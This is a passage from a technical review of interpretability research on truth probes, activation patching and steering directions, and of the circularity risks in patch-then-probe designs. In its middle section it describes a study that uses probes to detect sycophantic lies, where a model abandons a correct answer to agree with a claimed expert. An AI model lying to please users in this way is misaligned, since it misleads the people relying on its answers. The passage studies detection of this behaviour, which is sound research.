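| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Larger than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Larger than and smaller than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

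The strongest direction, a difference of means fitted to cities and negated cities, made the model treat false translations almost as if they were true. Its effect was 0.85, compared with 0.33 for the logistic regression direction fitted to the same statements, though both probes classified translations about equally well. Some of the gap may be because the difference of means adds a longer vector. Across both larger models, and for changes from false to true and from true to false, the difference of means beat logistic regression in 14 of 16 comparisons on the truth datasets.

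Accuracy was a poor guide to these effects. Probes trained on both kinds of number comparison labelled translations more accurately than probes trained on "larger than" alone, but their difference-of-means effect was lower, at 0.26 compared with 0.71. One of the study's two authors wrote in a comment on the LessWrong post *how well do truth probes generalise* that adding negated statements about cities to the training data made the 13B probes slightly worse at reading translations. Yet the same addition raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85.

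In the 70B model, truth directions had effects between 0.54 and 1.03 on translations, even though patching had not shown the end-of-statement pattern for translations. The signal may be spread over many layers, in which case patching could miss it by replacing one hidden state at a time, while the intervention shifts the whole group. The added vector might also have worked through a dormant pathway that ordinary translations don't activate.

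### What the likely-text direction does to the claim

The 0.70 in the last row of the table complicates the claim that the intervention changed the model's representation of truth. The direction in that row came from passages that differ only in how probable their last token was, yet it had 82% of the effect of the best truth direction. Marks and Tegmark call it a surprisingly good baseline and leave the reason as an open question.

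Part of the reason may be the choice of test statements. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 among the translations, so a model that wrote TRUE after every likely statement would make few mistakes. Shifting either feature should therefore change the label in much the same way. The transfer tests separated truth from likelihood, but they measure only what a probe can read. The study has good evidence that truth is decodable at the full stop, but much weaker evidence that the model uses truth rather than likelihood to choose the label.

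Subtracting the direction from true statements, the reverse intervention, gives stronger evidence that the direction represents truth rather than likelihood. The effect was 0.97 for the direction from cities and negated cities, and 0.54 for the direction from likely text. In the 70B model the gap was wider, at 0.95 against 0.27. Gaps this large are hard to explain if the truth direction only represents how likely the text is.

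Negated translations would make a better test, because the likely ones are mostly false. If the model labels them correctly, it can't be relying on likelihood, so a direction that represents truth should still have its effect there, while one that represents likelihood should lose it. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the 0.70 came from the size of the disturbance alone.

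### What patching contributed

Marks and Tegmark could have skipped patching, trained a probe at every layer and kept the most accurate one. The LessWrong post reports a similar sweep on the chat version of the 13B model, with about 1,500 probes covering eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers, all trained at the last token of the text. Probes up to layer 9 did poorly. From layer 13 onwards, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80% of the accuracy available from training directly on the target dataset. The best probe, at layer 21, recovered an average of 92.8%, and many others did nearly as well.

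Such a broad plateau gives little reason to prefer one layer. The best-scoring layer, 21, is also six layers after the last one at which patching the full stop affected the answer in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, though the two numbers aren't strictly comparable because the prompts and the model version differ. A probe at layer 21 could read truth accurately from the full stop's hidden state even if later layers no longer used it, and shifting that hidden state would then not change the answer.

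Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose which token position to probe. A sweep over the last token of the full prompt would have found excellent probes for an uninteresting reason, since the hidden states there already contain the answer. They also used the patching results to choose which layers to shift together in the intervention.

Patching could not show whether the selected states represented truth, likelihood or association. Each published patching map shows only one pair of prompts, which is weak evidence for a location used on thousands of statements. The experiment also used the same TRUE or FALSE answer to select the states and to test the direction, so the design could be circular.

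### Why a model might represent truth at all

Next-token prediction doesn't obviously require a model to keep track of truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation for why models do so in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so knowing whether the text so far is reliable helps to predict the rest. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps of training. Much later it began to separate true from false linearly, and its predictions improved. Experiments on pretrained models supported this explanation, though it is only one possible way that models come to encode truth.

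### The direction changes with depth and wording

Marks and Tegmark probed one layer in each model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) reused the same city statements and trained a logistic probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

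In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on plain city statements was nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated statements, the same probe scored close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues measured what share of the variation related to truth lay along a direction that negation reverses, and what share lay along one that negation doesn't affect. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 and 0.10. At layer 12 they were equal, at about 0.33, and in later layers the second was larger, which is the crossover in the calculation with *T* and *A*.

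Layer 12 of 32 is at the same relative depth as layer 15 of 40, where Marks and Tegmark probed the 13B model. The models differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But if the 13B model was still partway through the change at layer 15, the hidden state at the full stop would have encoded association as well as truth. That would help explain why a direction fitted to likely text worked so well.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that researchers need to probe every layer, because no single layer is best for all tasks. They ran no interventions, so their results show where truth can be decoded but not which layers the model relies on. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) chose the layer and token by intervention. It fitted a direction at each layer and each of the last five tokens, then counted how often each direction switched the model's answer. In Qwen and Gemma models, the effect rose steeply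 between 60% and 75% of the way through the layers, much later than the 38% in LLaMA-2-13B.

The prompt also affects which direction a probe finds. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers, while different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions. Dropping the labelled examples between patching and probing, as Marks and Tegmark did, could therefore change the direction the probe finds. Their directions still had large effects when the examples were back in the prompt, so at least part of the direction carried over.

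In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma found a milder version of this dependence when they added context to statements. Across four models and four datasets, the directions with and without context were roughly perpendicular in early layers but converged in the middle layers. Adding context also generally moved the representations of true and false statements further apart.

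### The limits of transfer

When a probe fails on negated statements, the cause may lie as much in the model as in the probe. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tests this idea on models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, but it counts any score above 0.5 on the negated statements as success. Poulis and colleagues report that the probes in that study transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to broad sets of exam and trivia questions. They suspected that difficulty was part of the problem, so they kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder.

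One test used statements about whether exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, so the hidden states contained information about the answer. A probe trained on the same question with only two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city statements. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. The longer statements in this design are also harder, so length may account for some of the drop.

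Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more negative conclusion. They had models answer questions from seven datasets, covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Most pairs of probes from different datasets had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and the probes transferred poorly except between similar datasets, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions.

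"Orthogonal" overstates this a little. In the 3,584 dimensions of the Qwen model they used, two random directions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so 0.3 would be substantial overlap. Their labels also record whether the model's own answer is right, which depends on its skill and confidence at the task, while Marks and Tegmark asked whether a statement supplied by someone else was true.

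### One general direction or a sum of narrow ones

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and narrow truth directions exist side by side, so a probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists. They trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B for each of five types of truth: by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, and in ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four types.

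The same probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies. To collect these, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. A case counted as a lie if the model changed its original answer to agree with the user. The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction. But a single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best specialised probe.

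This shows that one linear probe can serve every domain, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general direction exists. But the model may not have one shared feature for truth. Suppose truth lies along *u* in one domain and along *v* in another, and the hidden states for each domain hardly vary along the other's direction. A probe along *u* + *v* will then work in both. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as one made by adding the weights of the separate probes, which is close to this example.

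Ordinary cosine similarity was only a moderate guide to transfer, explaining 56% of the variation in scores. Ying and colleagues raised this to 98% with a version that weights each dimension by its variance in the test data:

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here *w₁* and *w₂* are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This quantity equals the correlation between the scores the two probes give to the same texts, so it is unsurprising that it predicts transfer so well. But it shows that two probes' weights can look nearly unrelated even when the probes agree on almost every text.

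The intervention results give the general direction less support. In Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues measured how much a direction raised the log probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one on 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one domain raised it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, changing the ratio of the two probabilities by 5% to 7%. The general direction also included variation related to sycophancy, which had little to do with factual questions. Even so, the model may hardly use the direction that detects truth across the widest range of domains.

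*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a similar split, in which a linear probe recovered truth perfectly but adding small amounts of the probe's direction changed nothing. In one of the two conditions, the model gave no truthful answers before the intervention, so the experiment could have detected only an increase in truthful answers.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

All of these probes place every statement on a line from false to true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no basis for either verdict. They wrote statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and trained separate detectors for true, false and neither. Across 16 models, they report that truth and falsehood are not encoded symmetrically and that "neither" has a separate signal. They also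 found that common probing methods gave no reliable direction that transferred, and in some settings did worse than asking the model directly.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticise Marks and Tegmark, among others, for assuming that the last token holds the signal. The criticism is only partly fair, since Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop after patching had shown that it affected the answer. But they patched only between true and false statements, so the full stop may not be the position that encodes whether a city is unfamiliar to the model. The translations in the 70B model show that even the true-or-false signal can be elsewhere. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad avoid fixing the position in advance by training on every token in a statement. Their method selects tokens by how well they separate the labels, without testing whether changing them would affect the model's answer.

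## Using the outcome of each patch as the label

In the studies so far, researchers used patching to select the hidden states to probe, and took the labels from the facts or from the model's own answers. Patching can also supply the labels. The researcher patches many hidden states one at a time, records whether each patch produced the right answer, and trains a probe to predict that outcome from the hidden state alone. This way, the researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand what the successful hidden states have in common.

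### The arithmetic study

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, asked whether a single hidden state from that chain holds enough information to solve the problem. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the 1,319 word problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, once with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and once with a direct prompt for the final number only. LLaMA solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without.

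They then replaced the hidden state at the last token of the direct prompt with the hidden state at one token of the chain, taken from the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every token of the chain at every other layer. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of problems in LLaMA and 99.7% in Qwen, even though the chains had failed on 10% to 15% of the problems.

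A problem counted as solved if any of its thousands of patches worked. When Mehrafarin and colleagues fixed one relative position and layer for all problems, the best choice was in the first quarter of the chain and recovered 80%, close to what LLaMA scores when it writes out its reasoning. An early hidden state may therefore do little more than switch the model from answering directly to reasoning in writing. Consistent with this, patches that led LLaMA to write out full reasoning succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those that produced only a short answer.

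As a control, they replaced the vectors behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of those patches still gave the right answer.

### Labels for 25 tasks

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used these outcomes as labels. They kept the same two models and added StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, and 23 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which cover topics including logic, dates, spatial puzzles and sarcasm. This gave 9,120 questions. To limit computation, they patched only three late layers in each model: 27, 29 and 31 of LLaMA's 32, and 23, 25 and 27 of Qwen's 28. Their main results come from layer 29 in LLaMA and layer 25 in Qwen.

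They called a hidden state "recovering" if the patched run gave the right answer and "failed" if it gave a wrong answer or no readable one. On average over the tasks, 17% of hidden states were recovering in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen. The direct prompt without a patch scored 46% in LLaMA and 52% in Qwen, so a randomly chosen patch lowers accuracy on average.

### What the probe can predict

Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a linear probe for each task and layer, and tested it only on questions whose chains it had not seen. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a probe that always predicted "failed" would be right 83% of the time in LLaMA. They instead used AUROC, which depends only on how well the probe ranks recovering states above failed ones. Suppose two recovering states score 0.9 and 0.4, and three failed ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a recovering state with a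 failed one, and the recovering state scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The probes averaged 0.84 in LLaMA, ranging from 0.71 to 0.92 across tasks, and 0.80 in Qwen, ranging from 0.52 to 0.93.

Patches from early tokens succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a hidden state's position in the chain. To check this, Mehrafarin and Konstas used control tasks, introduced by Hewitt and Liang in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task replaces the real labels with artificial ones unrelated to the property, to measure how well a probe can do without it. One control gave every position in the chain a fixed random label, and probes trained on it scored 0.62 in LLaMA and 0.60 in Qwen. The other shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes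 trained on it scored only 0.55 and 0.53, so position explains a small part of the result.

Neither control removes differences between questions. Suppose 30% of hidden states are recovering in half the questions and 4% in the other half, which averages to 17%. A probe that detected only which half a question belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.73, even though it couldn't distinguish between hidden states from the same chain. Questions did differ in this way in the arithmetic study, where a problem with a correct chain had a larger share of successful patches than one with an incorrect chain in about 82% of comparisons. Computing the AUROC within each chain and averaging the results would show how well the probe distinguishes individual hidden states.

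The probe may also be detecting whether the patched run produces a usable answer. Six of the tasks have only two possible answers, so a patched run that gave one of them at random would be right about half the time. In LLaMA, only 13% to 22% of hidden states were recovering on five of the six, which suggests that many runs gave no readable answer. In Qwen, where 46% were recovering on these tasks, the probes averaged 0.70, compared with 0.83 in LLaMA. LLaMA's weakest probe was also on the one two-answer task where nearly half its hidden states were recovering. The probes seem better at detecting patches that spoil the output than at separating right answers from wrong ones.

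Probes transferred weakly to other tasks. A probe trained on one task scored above 0.5 on another in 587 of 600 pairs in each model, with an average of 0.66 in LLaMA and 0.63 in Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better between tasks of the same reasoning type (0.71 in LLaMA and 0.67 in Qwen) than between tasks of different types (0.65 and 0.62). In LLaMA, probes trained on arithmetic scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on other types.

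### A direction for each question

For the intervention, Mehrafarin and Konstas did not use the probes' weights, which were far from the difference between the class means, for the reason Haufe and colleagues gave. They built a separate direction for each question from its own chain:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻

Here c⁺ is the average of the question's recovering states and c⁻ the average of its failed ones. Before the model began its answer, they rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt once, at one layer, so that it pointed along *d* and kept its length. The table gives the average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

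| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated to the question's recovering mean | 80% | 82% |
| Rotated to the question's direction *d* | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the question's failed mean | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average of *d* over the task | 46% | 50% |

When each question had its own direction, the direct prompt beat chain-of-thought prompting while generating about 19 tokens per question instead of about 200. It also correctly answered 64% (LLaMA) and 70% (Qwen) of the questions that both ordinary prompts got wrong. The factor of 0.5 was the best of three values tried on these same questions, but the other two scored within about two points of it.

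The average direction for each task gave no gain, even though it was tested on the same questions it came from. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that each direction is specific to its question, and that for most questions there is a direction in the model's hidden-state space that leads to the correct answer.

### How much the answer key could explain

The researchers had to know a question's correct answer to sort its hidden states into recovering and failed. They tested the probe on new questions but not the directions, so information from the answer key could have passed into *d*.

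The labels give an upper limit on how much selection could contribute. In LLaMA, 96% of questions had at least one recovering state, and in Qwen 97% did, so someone with the answer key could reach those scores by choosing a patch that had already worked for each question. That would be 50 points above the direct prompt in LLaMA and 45 in Qwen. The directions gained only 39 and 34 points, so selection could account for all of their gain.

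A toy case shows how it could do so even if the model had no idea of the answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each hidden state in its chain pushes the patched run towards "yes" or "no" at random:

h = m + au

where *m* is common to all the hidden states, *u* is a direction that produces "yes", and *a* is 1 or −1. If the correct answer is "yes", the recovering states are those with a = 1, and

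d = (m + u) − 0.5(m − u) = 0.5m + 1.5u

If the correct answer is "no", the labels swap and d = 0.5m − 1.5u. In both cases d produces the correct answer and the failed mean produces the wrong one. Over a task with equal numbers of each answer, d averages 0.5m, which favours neither answer. A probe trained across questions would perform at chance, because a hidden state that pushes towards "yes" is labelled recovering for some questions and failed for others.

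The next table sets these predictions against five results. Its first row, a task about judging causes, fits all of them closely.

| Task and model | Probe AUROC | Direct prompt | Question's own *d* | Failed mean | Task average of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Judgement, Qwen | 0.52 | 56% | 86% | 28% | 57% |
| StrategyQA, Qwen | 0.64 | 69% | 92% | 29% | 68% |
| Boolean Expressions, LLaMA | 0.71 | 58% | 100% | 7% | 54% |
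| GSM8K, LLaMA | 0.77 | 9% | 86% | 6% | 32% |
| Multistep Arithmetic, LLaMA | 0.88 | 0% | 82% | 1% | 48% |

On Causal Judgement, the probe found almost nothing in common among recovering states from different questions, yet the directions built from those states raised accuracy by 30 points. That gain most likely came from the answer key.

The arithmetic rows look different. The answer can be almost any number, so a random push would rarely hit the right one, and the direction averaged over the task gave a real improvement: 23 points on GSM8K and 48 on Multistep Arithmetic. Any single question contributes very little to that average. The likely explanation, from the earlier study, is that the patch gets the model to write out its working, and LLaMA wrote 39 and 55 tokens on these tasks when given the question's own direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via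 Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports a compatible result for attention heads: patches from a different question had a weaker but still meaningful effect. On 22 of the 25 tasks, though, the answer is a single word or letter.

Finding a suitable direction is also less surprising on those 22 tasks, because LLaMA has only three layers left after layer 29 and the intervention acts on the position that produces the first word of the answer. A direction that produces "B" there probably exists for every multiple-choice question, including those where "B" is wrong. A direction obtained from the desired output can even have a larger effect than the model's own computation. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), distributed alignment search trained a direction to produce the answer "terrible", and this direction moved the output three times as far as patching the whole vector did.

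Few of the paper's controls address the effects of selecting hidden states by patch outcome. The low score of the mean built from failed patches shows that not every average of hidden states from the chain will work, but the same answer key defines that mean, so we would expect selection to give it a low score. Varying the length of the inserted vector showed that its direction matters more than its size, but this would also be true if the direction merely carried the answer. The random vectors in the arithmetic study rule out some effects of disturbance, but Mehrafarin and colleagues did not sort those vectors by outcome and build directions from the successful ones.

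The task average is the most informative control because it nearly removes the influence of each question's own answer, and under this control the gain disappears. But averaging would also remove any real progress the model had made on a particular question, such as an intermediate sum. Selection could therefore account for anywhere from a small part of the gain to all of it, and probably accounts for most of it on the two-answer tasks.

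### What a fair test would need

Research on self-correction, in which a model reviews and revises its own answer, had the same problem. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced earlier gains to using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with that help, but fell to 41.8% after two rounds without it, because the model often abandoned correct answers.

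A fair test of the directions would likewise use the correct answers to the test questions only for the final scoring. Holding back some hidden states from each question would not be enough, because the correct answer would still be used to sort the rest. Instead, a researcher could train the probe on other questions, use it to score the hidden states in a new question's chain, and build *d* from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. If the probe has learned which hidden states help, accuracy should rise.

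The result would have to beat the 69% and 77% that chain-of-thought prompting scored, because this method also needs the written chain. It should also beat the average of all the hidden states in the chain, taken without sorting them. Huang and colleagues argue for comparing methods at equal compute. In their test, a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. The figure of 19 tokens per question excludes the compute used to build the direction, which for LLaMA took a full chain and about 185 patched runs per question at a single layer.

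A second check would aim for a wrong answer. The researcher would pick an incorrect option for each question, label the hidden states that lead to it as "recovering", and build *d* as before. If the model then gave that option about 85% of the time, the method would be a way to produce any chosen answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a related design, pushing correct "yes" answers towards "no" and vice versa, with random directions for comparison.

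Patch outcomes can also serve as labels without an answer key, if the label records what the patched model outputs instead of whether the output is correct. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether a patch would change its completion of a factual sentence, and if so, what the new completion would be. It predicted the outcome exactly in 64% of cases, compared with 54% for a Llama model trained on the same outcomes and 5% for Qwen without this training.

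Mehrafarin and Konstas tried one method that needs neither a chain nor an answer key for the new question. They trained a regression model to predict a question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but intervening with the predicted direction left accuracy the same as with no intervention.

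## Circularity: when the first step guarantees the second

A patch-then-probe study selects hidden states because patching them changes the model's answer, then reports further findings about those same states. If the selection guaranteed those findings, they add no evidence. Brain-imaging researchers debated this problem at length in 2009, and their work helps distinguish harmless from harmful selection.

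### Double dipping in brain imaging

A functional MRI scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes, called voxels, and records a signal related to blood flow in each. Researchers usually select the voxels that respond to their experiment and study only those. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues call it double dipping when the same data set is used both to select voxels and to analyse them.

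They demonstrated the danger with an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the scans to select voxels whose activity differed between any two conditions. Then they trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered runs. The classifier identified both the object's category and the kind of judgement with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

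The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. Splitting the data hadn't prevented this, because the selection had already used both halves and kept voxels that happened to behave alike in each. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the kind of judgement and to about 75% for the object's category. Both findings had looked convincing in the original analysis, but only the one about categories was real.

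The problem can occur even when the selected region really is active. In simulations, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located it by comparing A with D, with a strict correction for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B in the same data. A came out significantly higher than B in 20 of 100 simulations, where a sound test would give about 5. The selection included some voxels at the region's edge partly because noise had raised their response to A.

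Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, found a similar error behind implausibly high correlations. Brain scans and personality tests vary when researchers repeat them, so Vul and colleagues expected correlations between the two to reach 0.74 at most, yet published values went as high as 0.96. In 28 of the 53 articles for which they obtained details of the analysis, the researchers had picked voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show how little such a correlation means, Vul and colleagues compared ten days of temperature readings from an Alaskan island with 3,315 stocks. The stocks whose correlation with the temperature passed a high threshold had an average correlation of −0.87.

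According to Kriegeskorte and colleagues, selection is harmless when the result is statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. This means that if the effect didn't exist, the selection wouldn't make it more likely to appear. Researchers can meet this condition by testing on separate data, or by selecting on grounds unrelated to the result, such as anatomy. Even a criterion that seems neutral can bias a comparison of A with B, such as selecting voxels by their total response to both. If the experiment includes more data for A, the average for B is noisier, so the voxels with the highest totals tend to be those in which noise raised B.

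### The same examples select and test

In a patch-then-probe study, the closest match to double dipping is selecting hidden states and testing them on the same prompts. Chance enters through the researcher's choice of prompts rather than through anything like scanner noise, since the same patch on the same prompts gives the same score every time. A hidden state may score highly on five pairs of cities because of some quirk of those names, and poorly on the next fifty.

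Suppose a researcher keeps every hidden state with an average recovered fraction above 0.5, then reports that the selected states recover 0.6 on average. The selection guaranteed an average above 0.5 on the prompts used, but not on new ones. A probe trained and tested on the same few prompts is also certain to succeed, though it may fail on others. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note that a flat boundary can always separate 100 points in a 100-dimensional space, even if both classes come from the same distribution, and a hidden state in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 dimensions.

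The researcher can use the same prompts to select the states and train the probe, as long as the test prompts are used for neither. In cross-validation, which holds out a different part of the data each time, the researcher has to repeat the selection for each split. Test prompts that only put new names into an old template may not be different enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends combining patching with held-out families of prompts. Marks and Tegmark largely avoided this form of circularity because they used patching maps of single prompt pairs to choose the full stop, then tested their probes on thousands of other statements.

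Testing on new prompts guards only against results that arise by chance. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analysis of noise from circular analysis of knowledge, in which an apparent discovery follows from something researchers already knew. Such a result will hold up on any amount of new data.

### The same contrast defines the patch and the label

In the Chicago example, the clean and corrupted prompts differ in whether the last statement is true, which is also what the probe's labels record. This looks circular because, if patching finds a place where a true and a false statement have different hidden states, a probe trained there might seem guaranteed to tell true statements from false ones.

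A successful patch does guarantee something. If the Toronto and Chicago runs had identical hidden states at some location, swapping one for the other would change nothing. A change in the answer therefore proves that the two states differ, and the difference between two vectors is always a direction that separates them. So for each prompt pair *i* on which the patch works, there is some direction wᵢ for which

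wᵢ · h_clean,i > wᵢ · h_corrupted,i

A linear probe has to use a single direction and a single threshold for all the pairs, but the patching results don't guarantee that the different pairs' directions agree.

Patching is bound to succeed at the city's name, even when a probe for truth can't work there. Before the first layer, swapping Chicago's vector for Toronto's gives a recovery score of exactly 1 on every pair. But each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state over "Toronto" is the same whether the statement goes on to place Toronto in Canada or in Japan. If every city appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, no probe at that location can do better than guessing.

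The probe can fail even when the hidden state contains enough information to determine whether the statement is true. Let *x* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for one containing "not". Let *y* be 1 if the city is in the country named and −1 if it isn't. Suppose that the hidden state is (*x*, *y*), and that later layers multiply the two numbers and answer TRUE if the product is positive.

| Statement | Hidden state | Answer |
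|---|---|---|
| Toronto is in Canada | (1, 1) | TRUE |
| Chicago is in Canada | (1, −1) | FALSE |
| Chicago is not in Canada | (−1, −1) | TRUE |
| Toronto is not in Canada | (−1, 1) | FALSE |

Patching the hidden state of any true statement into any false one changes the answer to TRUE. But the hidden states of the true statements average (0, 0), as do those of the false ones, so the difference of means is zero, and no straight line puts more than three of the four statements on the correct side. The direction from false to true is (0, 2) for plain statements and (0, −2) for negated ones.

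A probe trained only on plain statements would read *y*, so it would label every new plain statement correctly and every negated one wrongly. Its success on new plain pairs is evidence that those pairs share a direction, which the patches didn't guarantee. Calling that direction "truth" would still be a mistake, because the probe fails on negated statements.

In real models, too, the direction can differ between sets of inputs. Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions in the 13B model but along the same direction in the 70B model. In the 7B model, the statements grouped by surface features instead, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, almost every question had at least one successful patch, but the average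 direction for a task gave no overall gain in accuracy.

A hidden state can also influence a model's output without being readable by a given method. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which carry a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, into a new prompt. These vectors can steer a model even where the logit lens, which converts a hidden state directly into next-token scores, cannot read the result. A trained probe might succeed where the logit lens fails, so this finding is only partial evidence about probes.

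The shared contrast does make the results harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists patching several correlated variables at once among the main risks of activation patching. Truth, association and likelihood all change when Toronto replaces Chicago, and they tend to vary together among plain city statements, so any of them could make both the patch and the probe succeed.

To avoid this circularity, the researcher can select states with one contrast and test the probe on statements in which the correlated properties no longer occur together. Marks and Tegmark did this with negated statements, number comparisons and their likely-text control. The researcher can also vary the contrast used for patching. For example, a false statement about Chicago can be made true by changing the country instead of the city, or by adding "not" (and padding the other prompt to the same length).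 If the same hidden states score highly each time, the result is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one kind of swap.

### The same output defines the behaviour and the property

Marks and Tegmark suspected that the hidden states at the end of the statement encode truth, partly because patching those states changes whether the model writes TRUE or FALSE. These two words define the behaviour that patching measures, and they also suggest truth as the property to probe for. A probe meant to detect whether the model represents a statement as true may therefore detect only which word the model is about to write.

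The extreme case is the last token's hidden state after the final layer. In a LLaMA model, the logit difference there is, apart from a positive scaling factor,

logit(TRUE) − logit(FALSE) = (u_TRUE − u_FALSE) · h

where u_TRUE and u_FALSE are fixed vectors in the model's output step. All three steps of a patch-then-probe study can now succeed without revealing anything about truth:

1. Patching this hidden state gives a recovered fraction of exactly 1.
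2. A linear probe with the weights u_TRUE − u_FALSE predicts which of the two words the model prefers on every prompt, including new ones.
3. Adding enough of this direction changes the answer from FALSE to TRUE.

None of this depends on what the model has learned, so it would also be true of a network with random weights. If the labels come from the facts instead of the model's answers, this direction is as accurate as the model's own choice between the two words. So if a model labels 90% of statements correctly, a probe accuracy of 90% at this location is not a new finding.

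For patching, researchers often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which makes the problem worse. On these prompts, a probe for truth and a probe for the next word have the same accuracy, so researchers should add the wrongly answered statements back before probing.

The guarantee weakens at earlier positions. Marks and Tegmark probed bare statements, so nothing in the input would lead the model to prepare the word TRUE at the full stop, and their probes were not guaranteed to succeed. But their intervention restored the labelled examples and the closing "This statement is:", so a direction could work by making the word TRUE more likely, without affecting any representation of whether the statement is true.

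Reversing the answer code in half the prompts would separate these possibilities. The labelled examples in those prompts would use FALSE for true statements, while the other prompts would use TRUE as usual. If the model follows both codes reliably, a probe trained on ordinary prompts will get every reversed prompt wrong if it detects the coming word and right if it detects truth. The same design can test the intervention. If the direction represents truth, shifting a false statement towards "true" should make the model write TRUE under the ordinary code and FALSE under the reversed one, whereas a direction for the word itself would favour TRUE under both. Wong and colleagues used a similar idea when they reassigned the letters of multiple-choice options.

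A claim about belief also needs evidence from other behaviour. If shifting the hidden states makes the model treat Chicago as a Canadian city, its answers to related questions, such as which currency people use there, should change. Even a probe that passes these tests might track something narrower than truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish truth from similar properties such as "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

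### Testing the direction only where patching pointed

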